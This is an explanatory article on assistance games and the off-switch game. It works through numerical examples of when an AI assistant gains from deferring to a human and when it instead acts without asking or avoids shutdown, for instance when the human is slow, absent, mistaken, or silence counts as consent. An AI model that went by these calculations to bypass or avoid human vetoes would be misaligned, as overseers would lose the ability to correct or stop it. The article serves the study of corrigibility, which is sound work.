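# Do assistance-game results on deference survive a slow, absent or mistaken human?

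## What is an assistance game, and what does it mean for an assistant to defer?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without fully knowing what the person wants. The two players, a human and an assistant, receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the goal that determines it. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study how an assistant can infer a person's goal from their behaviour, and whether it has any reason to let that person stop it. Alan Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014, in which a digital assistant infers a user's hidden goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring people's goals by watching them act. The 2016 version is "cooperative"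 because the person being watched is also a player, who benefits if the assistant learns the goal. Assistance games are also called CIRL, after the initials of the paper's title.

### Utility, belief and expected value

In an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the framework's originators, a software assistant can book Alice into an expensive hotel. Neth (2025) develops the example further in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The *utility* of the booking is a number for how good it would be for Alice, all things considered, where zero is the utility of not booking. The assistant doesn't know this number, but it has a *belief* about it, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible numbers. Here, every value between −40 and 60 is equally likely. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For booking, that average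 is 10, so an assistant that maximises expected value and can only book or not book will book.

The assistant has a third option, which is to propose the hotel and let Alice decide. She approves if the stay has positive value to her and refuses if it has negative value. The assistant believes that she will approve with probability 60% and that the stays she approves are worth 30 on average. A refusal yields zero. Proposing therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. The whole gain comes from the 40% of cases in which Alice's refusal prevents a loss, which averages 20.

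That difference of 8 is the *deference incentive*, Δ. It is the expected payoff of leaving the decision to the human minus the expected payoff of the best choice the assistant could make alone. When Δ is positive, the assistant does better by leaving the decision to Alice.

### The parts of the game

The full model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the odds of the next state once both have acted. It also has a goal, written θ, and a reward function R that depends on the state, both actions and θ. The starting state and the goal are drawn at random before play begins. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the odds used in the draw, and these odds are the assistant's *prior belief*. At each step the players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. A discount factor can make later rewards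 count for less.

The order of moves varies from paper to paper. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both collect the reward.

The assistant shares the human's payoff but does not adopt the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of people whose morning behaviour reveals a desire for coffee. A robot that copied this desire would want coffee itself. In the game, the assistant's objective is always the human's reward, and learning about θ only makes it better at producing that reward.

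Because the human knows θ and acts on it, everything the human does is evidence about θ. The assistant raises the probability of goals that make the observed action likely and lowers the probability of the rest. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. The human broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the correct height and broke the other excess blocks. It could learn from the broken block only because it still gave lower walls some probability. In tests with real players, the assistant significantly cut the number of actions they needed.

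Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of training AI assistants. That method rewards responses that human raters prefer, so a response that fools the rater earns the same reward as a good one. Training a model to get a high rating on a single reply also does little to encourage clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the human's true goal, regardless of what the human says about it.

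In CIRL the human also has a reason to teach, because the human is a player who can choose actions to inform the assistant. Fern's version treated the person as part of the environment. In a small example from the 2016 paper, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items, then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an assistant that started with no leaning either way would see two staples, infer that the human prefers them, and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 in the first step but adds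 4.1 to the value of what the assistant makes.

Such teaching fails if the assistant reads the human's moves too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. A literal-minded robot interprets each block as if the human were building alone. If the human wants one shape and this robot initially gives the other a probability above two-thirds, the human cannot prevent the wrong structure with any placement. A robot that treats the same placement as a deliberate hint identifies the right shape after one move. Sharing a payoff with the human therefore does not guarantee that the robot will understand a correction.

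### The off switch

An assistant with a fixed objective gains nothing by deferring. Its designer has set the hotel's value at 10, and nothing Alice does can change that. If she lets the booking go ahead with probability *p*, proposing it is worth 10*p* to the assistant, while booking outright is worth 10. The two are equal when *p* is 1, and otherwise proposing is worse. To the assistant, Alice's veto is a random obstacle, like a power cut, and removing it raises the expected payoff whenever *p* is below 1. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The assistant doesn't need a survival instinct to have a motive for avoiding the veto, because an ordinary objective is enough.

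Such an assistant is not *corrigible*, a term introduced by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. Nayebi (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a system that stays open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. The MIRI and Oxford group tried to write utility functions that would make an AI respond safely to a shutdown button, and reported that none of their proposals met all their requirements.

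In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried another approach, making the assistant uncertain about the objective to see whether it would behave corrigibly. Their assistance game has a single round, in which the assistant moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a payoff of zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The hotel case has the same structure, with "no booking" in place of "off".

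Their central result is that an assistant never loses by waiting if the human allows the action exactly when it benefits her. If the assistant gives some probability to the action's being good for her and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. High confidence makes this advantage small but does not remove it. If the assistant's belief about the hotel instead runs evenly from −10 to 90, it is 90% sure that Alice would like the place. Booking outright is then worth 40 and proposing is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls from 8 to 0.5.

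### Deferring and asking

An assistant *defers* when it leaves the decision to the human and abides by it. It *asks* when it requests information from the human but keeps the decision itself. Both begin with a question to Alice. If the assistant is deferring, her answer is *binding*, meaning that it settles what happens, as a working off switch does. If the assistant is only asking, her answer is *advisory*, so the assistant weighs it as evidence and may overrule it.

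If Alice's answers are always right, the distinction makes no practical difference, because an assistant that maximises her utility would follow them anyway. Neth shows that the two differ once there is a small error rate. Take the same belief, running from −10 to 90, and suppose that 2% of the time Alice's reply is the opposite of what she really prefers, because of a bad line or self-deception. With a binding answer, the proposal is now worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking outright. With an advisory answer, the assistant can allow for the chance that her reply is wrong. After a "no", there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Stays she would like are worth 45 on average and stays she would dislike only −5, so booking against her "no" has an expected value of nearly 3. The assistant therefore books whatever she says, for an expected value of 40. Neth reasonably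 calls this "cold comfort", since listening to Alice does the assistant no harm but her refusal doesn't change what it does.

Advisory answers are harmless here because of a general principle about information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the same idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, put it as "look before you leap if looking is free". Write *e* for a possible answer and *a* for an act. Then:

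Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[U(*a*)]

The left side is the expected value of hearing the answer and then choosing the best act given that answer. The right side is the value of choosing now. The act that is best now is still available after every answer, so the left side cannot be lower. It is higher when some answer would make a different act better.

"Free" information requires giving up nothing, including time and other opportunities. The guarantee concerns expectations, so a particular piece of information can still mislead. Gathering the information must also leave the underlying facts unchanged. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this condition can fail in games, and cites a result that extra information can lower expected utility when actions change the probabilities of the states. Good also assumed an agent that is certain to revise its beliefs by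 the rules of probability. Neth doubts that a real machine could be certain of this, because exact revision is computationally intractable in general.

The way evidence arrives can also lead to worse decisions. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, and vice versa. Someone who glances and then bets 60 cents to win a dollar on whichever of "odd" or "even" looks likelier will always lose, and would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether a glance really yields evidence of that kind, but the example shows that the principle needs an assistant that can tell exactly what answer it has received.

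Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their off-switch result as "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem on the value of information. The analogy is fair if the human is always right. But the theorem's proof relies on the listener being free to ignore the information, and an assistant that must obey the answer doesn't have that freedom. The theorem supports asking the human, though whether deferring is worthwhile depends on the human who answers.

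### Four ways a human can fall short

In the original example, Alice always replies immediately and correctly. A real Alice may be absent and never reply. The probability that she replies is her *availability*, α. She may be present but slow, so that the room sells out before she answers. Answering many queries may also burden her more than a bad hotel would. She may be wrong. The probability that her answer is right, when she gives one, is her *accuracy*, *q*. It was 98% in Neth's example and would be far lower for the toddler whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine alone in a self-driving car with an off switch. Or she may reason perfectly well but be misled because she has less information than the assistant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), assistants to perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown for this reason, even when both play optimally.

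An assistant can meet all four in the same person on the same day, and they may push its incentives in different directions. For each, the question is whether deferring still beats the assistant's best choice alone, by how much (Δ), and what the assistant does instead when deferring is no longer better.

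## What does the off-switch proof assume about the human?

The proof in *The Off-Switch Game* uses each property of its ideal human at a particular line. An example with two outcomes makes those lines easy to check. Suppose Alice's assistant finds an old folder on her computer and considers deleting it. With probability 0.8 the folder is clutter, and deleting it is worth 10 to her. With probability 0.2 she still needs it, and deleting it is worth −20. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.

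If the assistant has to choose alone, deleting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it deletes. Suppose instead that it proposes the deletion to Alice, and that she always knows whether she needs the folder. She allows the deletion if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad, so proposing is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The deference incentive Δ is therefore 8 − 4 = 4.

### The payoff table

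Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write U for the value of the action to the human, and set out the game as a table:

| Assistant's move | Human switches it off | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's move makes no difference if the assistant acts at once or switches itself off, so all the model's assumptions about consulting a person are in the two cells of the top row.

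The table has only two columns, so the human always moves. Modelling a human who says nothing would require another column and a rule for filling it. The proof also assumes that nothing changes while the assistant waits, because U is the same whether the assistant acts at once or waits for Alice to allow the action. Finally, it assumes that asking Alice doesn't change what she wants, though Neth notes that a real proposal might.

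The proof also assumes that consulting her doesn't reduce the payoff. If it reduced the payoff by *c*, the top row would read −*c* and U − *c*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. In its version, the human first tells the assistant some of her preferences, and these messages are "cheap talk", game theory's term for communication that doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

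Finally, the proof assumes that the human understands what she is allowing. In the model, the assistant names an action, waits, and then does exactly what it named, so Alice judges the actual deletion, not a flattering description of it. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves humans who are unsure about the robot's plans to future work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* notes that earlier theory on shutdown generally assumed that humans know everything the AI does.

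### The human's policy and the assistant's belief about it

In the proof, a function π(U) gives the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her. If Alice is always right, π(10) = 1 and π(−20) = 0, while if she tosses a coin, both are 0.5. Because π depends on U, her choice can respond to the quantity that the assistant can't see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes this explicit by adding an opening move in which "Nature", a stand-in for chance, picks U and reveals it to the human but not to the robot.

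Proposing yields U with probability π(U) and otherwise 0. The assistant's best choice alone yields the larger of E[U] and 0, where E stands for an average over the assistant's belief. The incentive is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The same quantity can be written as the smaller of two comparisons:

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] )

The expected advantage of proposing over acting at once is E[−U(1 − π(U))], the losses that the human's refusals prevent minus any gains they block. The expected advantage of proposing over switching off is E[π(U)U], the gains from what she allows minus any losses she lets through. In the folder case these are 4 and 8. The assistant's incentive to propose is the smaller figure, because on its own it would pick the better of acting at once and switching off.

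These averages depend on the assistant's beliefs about both U and π. Suppose that Alice is always right but the assistant thinks she tosses a coin. It then values proposing at 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than 4, so it deletes the folder without asking and forgoes the additional 4 it would have gained on average by deferring. If instead Alice tosses a coin and the assistant thinks she is always right, it still defers, and earns 2 on average instead of the 8 it expected. The incentive to defer therefore weakens when the assistant believes that the human is unreliable, whether or not the belief is true.

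The proof avoids this complication by using a single π for both the real human and the assistant's model of her. Benavoli and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that the starting belief about the human's utility and the amount of noise in her choices are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them and know that the other does. They concede that the starting belief is unlikely to be common knowledge in real applications.

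### Theorem 1: a human who is always right

For the main theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is *rational*, which they define by a rule:

π(U) = 1 if U ≥ 0, and π(U) = 0 if U < 0

This condition is much stronger than the everyday meaning of "rational" suggests. A rational human never makes a mistake about whether an action is good for her, however small the benefit or harm. But she only needs to know the sign of U. Alice has to know that she needs the folder, but not whether losing it would reduce her utility by 20 or 2,000.

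With this rule in place, proposing yields U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. In other words, it yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0, so it is also at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of proposing, and the right side is the value of the best choice the robot can make alone. This gives the first part of Theorem 1, that Δ is never negative if the human is rational.

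The second part is that Δ is strictly positive if the assistant gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. With a rational human, the two comparisons become the expected gain from good actions, P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], and the expected loss avoided on bad ones, P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]. If U has any chance of being positive, it exceeds some positive number *u* with some probability ε > 0. The expected gain is then at least *u*ε, which is positive. The same argument works for losses, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is also positive.

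But Δ may be barely above zero, as it was when the assistant was 90% sure about the hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for normally distributed beliefs and find that it rises with the standard deviation and falls as the average moves away from zero. For an average of 4, Δ is about 3.1 if the standard deviation is 12, as in the folder case, about 0.9 if it is 6, and about 0.02 if it is 2. Since Δ is also the most that the assistant would give up to consult the human, an assistant that is nearly sure of itself will accept very little delay or expense.

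### Corollary 1: an assistant that is already certain

Theorem 1 gives a strict incentive only if the assistant is uncertain. Corollary 1 covers an assistant that is sure of U, and holds that deferring is then optimal only if the human is rational. Write *u* for the value it is sure of. There is nothing left to average, so Δ = π(*u*)*u* − max(*u*, 0), which gives:

- if *u* ≥ 0, Δ = −*u*(1 − π(*u*))
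- if *u* < 0, Δ = *u*π(*u*)

Neither expression can be above zero. For a good action, Δ is zero only if the human is sure to allow it, and for a bad one only if she is sure to stop it. If the assistant is certain the folder is clutter and thinks Alice would allow the deletion 90% of the time, then Δ = −10 × 0.1 = −1, so the assistant does better not to ask.

The preprint swaps these two cases, giving −U(1 − π(U)) for negative U and Uπ(U) for the rest. In the example just given, that would make Δ = +9. The printed expressions are never negative for any human, which contradicts the paper's next sentence, that Δ is non-negative only under the rational policy. The corollary is correct, and the slip does not affect Theorem 1. The preprint also introduces the corollary as a condition for Δ > 0, but Δ can never be positive when the assistant is certain. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues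 published in 2017 has Δ ≥ 0.

An assistant that is certain of the human's utility is indifferent about deferring even to a perfect human, and Benavoli and colleagues show that any penalty for communicating is then enough to stop it deferring. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility from 30 noisy choices, and a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. This follows from the mathematics, because such a robot acts as if it were certain and its human was sometimes wrong. The result matters in practice because Benavoli and colleagues treat keeping a single estimate as equivalent to learning utilities with an ordinary neural network.

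Whether the loss of deference is a problem depends on whether the assistant's certainty is justified. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted that an off switch is unnecessary if the inference is set up correctly and the uncertainty is really gone. The 2016 preprint is more cautious. It points out in a footnote that an assistant may know exactly what a person values and still lack a fact that the person has. Alice's assistant might know exactly how much she cares about contracts but not know that the folder contains the only copy of one.

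### A person and a lightning strike

Uncertainty alone doesn't produce the incentive either. An assistant with a fixed objective gains nothing from Alice's veto because it treats the veto as random. The same is true of an uncertain assistant when the interruption really is random. If a power cut might stop the deletion, so that it goes ahead with probability *p* whatever the folder contains, waiting is worth *p*E[U], or 4*p*, while deleting at once is worth 4. If E[U] were negative, waiting would be worse than leaving the folder alone.

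The reason is a standard result about decisions under uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know its reward will behave exactly the same if it replaces each uncertain reward with its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. The assistant learns nothing about the folder from a power cut, so it can rely on the average of 4, but it learns from Alice's refusal that she needs the folder.

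The next table compares Alice with a random event that blocks deletions equally often.

| What happens | Folder is clutter (0.8) | Alice needs it (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant deletes it | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Assistant leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice decides, and is always right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| A random event blocks one deletion in five | 8 | −16 | 3.2 |

Alice and the random event each stop 20% of deletions. Someone who only counted the interruptions couldn't tell them apart, yet Δ is 4 with Alice and −0.8 with the random event. A general identity shows where the difference comes from:

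E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] · E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the chance of approval rises and falls with the action's value. Both rows have the same product, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but the covariance is 4.8 for Alice and zero for the random event. When E[U] is positive, deferring is worthwhile if the covariance is larger than the loss from blocking the same share of actions at random, which is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem describes the same trade-off for normally distributed beliefs and humans who make mistakes.

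The paper says that the connection between the human's behaviour and U "distinguishes the off switch from a random failure", such as one caused by lightning. It uses the same contrast to explain why earlier work by MIRI and Oxford got no further than making a robot indifferent to its off switch. According to the paper, that work had modelled the button press as a chance event.

This argument doesn't require the veto to come from a person. A file checker that always recognised the folders Alice needs would have the same π and produce the same Δ of 4. A person whose answers are unrelated to the question is no better than the lightning. If Alice clicks "allow" on every request without reading it, Δ is zero. If she refuses every fifth request without reading it, Δ is −0.8.

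### Assumptions about the game and the assistant

Some of the proof's premises have nothing to do with the human's abilities, such as the premise that the game lasts a single round. Being switched off is worth 0, which is reasonable if nothing comes afterwards. But if the assistant has later work to do for Alice that is worth 25, and can do it only if it is still running, deleting the folder without asking is worth 4 + 25 = 29. If Alice presses the off switch whenever a deletion would be bad, proposing is worth 0.8 × (10 + 25) = 28. Δ falls to −1, even though she judges every deletion correctly.

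Alice could take the later work into account, but then she would let a bad deletion go ahead, because she would lose 20 with the folder and 25 with the assistant. She would never use the switch, and Δ would be zero. A better solution is to let her cancel the deletion without shutting the assistant down. Proposing is then worth 8 + 25 = 33, and Δ is 4 again. Theorem 1 therefore extends to a longer game more easily if refusing one action and ending the assistant's work are separate commands.

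The players also share a payoff, so each cell in the game's table has only one number. Sharing a payoff gives the human little reason to mislead the assistant. Benavoli and colleagues show that honest messages are always best for her, though they add that this can fail in a single game if random noise affects her later choice.

This premise is closely related to the premise that the human is right. Wängberg and colleagues model a human who picks the better option with probability *p* as a perfectly rational player. Her utility function is the correct one with probability *p* and its exact opposite otherwise. The assistant's calculation is the same whether Alice makes careless mistakes or sometimes works against herself. Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who minimises her own utility is a counterintuitive model of error, and prefer to add random noise to her judgement. For a single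 choice between two options, the two models differ mostly in interpretation, because any mistake means picking the worse option. But adding noise makes it easier to explain which mistakes are likely, since people more easily confuse options that are close in value.

Another premise is that the assistant starts with a correct belief about U. Theorem 1's conclusion that proposing is never worse holds even if this belief is wrong, because a rational human's decision gives the better result for every possible U. But a wrong belief can distort the size of the incentive to propose. If the assistant thinks there is only a 1% chance that Alice needs the folder, it calculates that Δ is 0.2. If the true chance is 20%, asking her is worth 4. The assistant would therefore not ask if doing so reduced U by 1, even though her answer would more than make up for the loss on average. If it has ruled out any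 chance that she needs the folder, it sees no benefit in asking.

Designers can strengthen an assistant's incentive to defer, Δ, by making it more uncertain about what the human wants, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer, where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the customer wants. The robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is more uncertain than that, it becomes worse at choosing what to propose, and its value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

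Neth argues that once human answers can be misleading, the need for a good prior undermines the purpose of the model. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences exactly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. The criticism is persuasive when the human is fallible. If she were infallible, a bad prior could make the assistant indifferent to deferring but couldn't give it a reason not to defer.

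Neth also questions whether the assistant will maximise expected utility. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow an agent to have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Agents that follow these theories sometimes prefer not to receive free information, in some cases because it might mislead them. This worry does not affect Theorem 1 itself if Alice's answer is binding, because her decision matches the better of deleting the folder and leaving it, whether the folder is clutter or something she needs. Even an assistant that considered only the worst case would have no reason to avoid asking her, though it could have one if she might be wrong.

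### The authors' own limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 relies on "the strong assumption that **H** is a rational actor", where **H** is the human, and that this assumption is untenable in many situations. They also warn that an agent overconfident about utility "will be difficult to correct". Their proposed future work includes studying a robot with more options, a cost for disabling the switch, and a second human.

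"The Off-Switch Game" presents its model as a simplified stand-in for situations that might involve many people and machines, long interactions, deception and physical coercion. It states a belief that the core insights will generalise to such cases, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also does not cover a robot that tries to influence the human's answer. The paper leaves that case to future work, stating only an expectation that the link with the value of information will remove any incentive to mislead the human.

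Hadfield-Menell was more guarded in the 2021 interview, telling Filan that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the methods then available for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough for systems powerful enough to be dangerous. He also said it was quite unclear what researchers were assuming about these agents, and that it was probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour converges on that of a fully rational agent.

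## How does the incentive to defer change when the human may not answer?

If Alice might not answer, the off-switch game needs a *fallback on silence*, a rule for what happens when no answer comes. The assistant can drop the action, go ahead with it, or decide for itself which to do.

The calculations below are a simple extension of the off-switch game, not a published theorem. Alice answers with probability α, her availability, and her answers are always correct. At first, we assume that whether she answers is independent of whether she needs the folder, that waiting causes no loss, and that the assistant knows α.

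### Three rules for silence

In the folder example, there was a 20% chance that Alice needed the folder. Deleting it without asking was worth 4, while proposing the deletion was worth 8 if Alice always answered.

If silence means *stop*, the assistant leaves the folder alone unless Alice approves. Proposing is then worth 8 when she answers and 0 when she doesn't, or 8α on average. Deleting without asking is still worth 4, so Δ = 8α − 4. The two options are equal at α = 0.5, and below that the assistant does better by deleting without asking. Under this rule, silence never causes a bad deletion, but it does prevent harmless ones, and that is the only loss it causes.

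If silence *returns the choice* to the assistant, proposing is worth 8α + 4(1 − α) = 4 + 4α, and Δ = 4α. This is never negative, because an unanswered proposal leaves the assistant with the same choice it had before. But the incentive shrinks as α falls, and the assistant acts on its own guess whenever nobody answers. At α = 0.1, it asks every time and still deletes a folder that Alice needs in 18% of cases, compared with 20% if it never asked.

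If silence means *consent*, the assistant goes ahead unless Alice objects. For this folder the result is again 4 + 4α, since the assistant would have deleted it anyway. The rules give different results for a second folder, with the same payoffs of 10 and −20, that Alice is as likely to need as not. Deleting it is worth −5 on average, so an assistant acting on its own would leave it alone, which is worth 0. If Alice always answers, the proposal is worth 5. If she may not answer and silence means consent, the proposal is worth 5α − 5(1 − α) = 10α − 5, so switching off is better when α is below 0.5.

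| Fallback on silence | Δ, folder needed 20% of the time | Δ, folder needed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8α − 4 | 5α |
| Return the choice | 4α | 5α |
| Consent | 4α | 10α − 5 |

The table follows a pattern that holds for any belief. Write Δ₁ for the incentive when the human always answers. If the fallback matches what the assistant would have done alone, then Δ = αΔ₁. If the fallback is the opposite, then

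Δ = αΔ₁ − (1 − α)|E[U]|

The last term is what the assistant expects to lose when silence commits it to the option it would have rejected.

If silence returns the choice to the assistant, Theorem 1 therefore holds as long as the human sometimes answers. Under the other two rules it can fail, and fewer missed replies are enough to make it fail when the assistant is confident. Take the assistant that was 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, for which booking was worth 40 and proposing 40.5. If silence means no booking, proposing is worth 40.5α, so the assistant will book without asking unless Alice answers more than 98.8% of the time.

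A cautious fallback can therefore backfire. Suppose that Alice answers 40% of the time. If silence means stop, proposing the first deletion is worth only 3.2, so the assistant deletes without asking and destroys a needed folder 20% of the time. If silence returns the choice to the assistant, it asks first and destroys a needed folder 12% of the time. The stop rule protects Alice only if something besides the assistant's own incentive prevents it from deleting without approval, as in designs that stop by default.

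Under all three rules, though, the value of proposing rises with α, so the assistant has no reason to time its requests for when Alice is away.

Makers of coding agents have already had to choose among these rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks its user multiple-choice questions. As Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, it waits indefinitely by default, which amounts to stopping. A user can instead set a time limit, after which the agent adopts whichever option was already selected, which is closer to consent. Anthropic's documentation also describes how developers can save the session, shut the program down and resume later, so that a late answer can still be used.

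### When silence counts as approval

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add a consent rule to a longer version of the off-switch game. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human has chosen to trust, the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati justify the simultaneous moves partly by noting that people can't monitor every decision in real time, so an absent human is treated as trusting the agent. In their gridworld simulation, the agent and the simulated human adapted to each other. The agent learned to ask near lava and the human learned to oversee there, so the human was available when needed, and the resulting path had no safety violations.

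That coordination can fail. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a collapsing shelf bracket. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and chooses to trust the robot. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100 and would not lead her to check, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

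If the operator treated the request itself as a warning, she would halt the retrieval, and Tong calculates that the pair would gain 96 on average compared with a robot that never asks. The result also depends on what happens when the operator ignores the request. The robot in this game can't withdraw its proposal, so the same accident follows. If an ignored request had stopped the retrieval, the loss would have been 100 instead of 840.

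An assistant can also use silence as evidence. Suppose that Alice objects to every bad deletion she sees, says nothing about the others, and is watching with probability α. The chance that an unopposed deletion of the first folder is bad is:

P(bad | silence) = 0.2(1 − α) / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − α))

When she says nothing, the risk is 2.4% if she watches 90% of the time, 11% if she watches half the time, and 20% if she never watches. The last figure is the same as the assistant's initial estimate, because silence from someone who never looks provides no information. An assistant that assumes she watches 90% of the time when she never does underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight.

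For the second folder, deletion is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in three. If Alice watches half the time (α = 0.5), her silence lowers the risk from 50% to exactly one in three, so the consent rule breaks even.

Repeated silence seems to be stronger evidence than a single silence, but that depends on why nobody objected. For example, an assistant might delete one kind of file every day for five days when there is a 20% chance that Alice needs all such files. If she has an independent 50% chance of watching each day, five days without an objection reduce the risk that she needs the files to 0.8%. If she is equally likely to be at her desk all week or away all week, the risk after five days is 11%, the same as after one.

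People also mean different things by silence. In the 2014 paper *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers to train an animated dog with rewards and punishments. Of these trainers, 125 mostly rewarded correct moves and stayed silent at wrong ones, while 6 mostly punished wrong moves and stayed silent at correct ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, and 3 rarely responded at all. A learner that treated silence as approval would have misinterpreted more than half of these people.

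Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, withholds a reward that she thinks the learner deserves with probability μ⁺, and withholds a punishment with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then:

- after a correct move, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

In the model, Alice's silence about the first folder can raise or lower the risk, depending on when she usually responds. With a 5% error rate, the risk rises from 20% to 83% if she praises every deletion she thinks is good and never complains, but falls to 1.3% if she complains about every deletion she thinks is bad and never praises.

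Loftin and colleagues also built an algorithm that infers a trainer's habits from cases where it has already learned the right move. In a study with people from dog-training forums, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version that assumed every trainer usually responds. These people had sat down to train the dog, so the result concerns what silence means when the person is attentive. It doesn't help an assistant tell whether a silent person is attentive or absent.

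Software can make that harder. When a question times out, the coding tool Cursor tells the model that the user skipped it, according to *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a thread on Cursor's user forum. Another thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes a user who let a question time out with an answer half typed. The agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". If Alice skips questions only when a folder doesn't matter, a real skip means that the deletion is safe, while a timeout leaves the risk at 20%. An agent that receives the same message in both cases can't tell them apart.

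### Silence that depends on the stakes

So far, we have assumed that Alice is as likely to answer about a folder she needs as about clutter. In practice, whether she answers usually depends on what she is being asked about. She may be too busy to answer because she is working on the project that the folder belongs to, or she may ignore routine requests and respond only to alarming ones.

She answers with probability α_c if the first folder is clutter and α_n if she needs it. If silence means stop, proposing the deletion is worth 8α_c, because a missing answer does no harm when she needs the folder. If silence means consent, proposing is worth 4 + 4α_n, because a missing answer does no harm when the folder is clutter. The value under each rule depends on only one of the two probabilities, so her overall answer rate can be a very misleading guide to it.

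| Alice's habit | α_c | α_n | Overall answer rate | Δ if silence means stop | Δ if silence means consent | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too busy when it matters | 90% | 10% | 74% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Answers only alarming requests | 10% | 90% | 26% | −3.2 | 3.6 | 2.7% |

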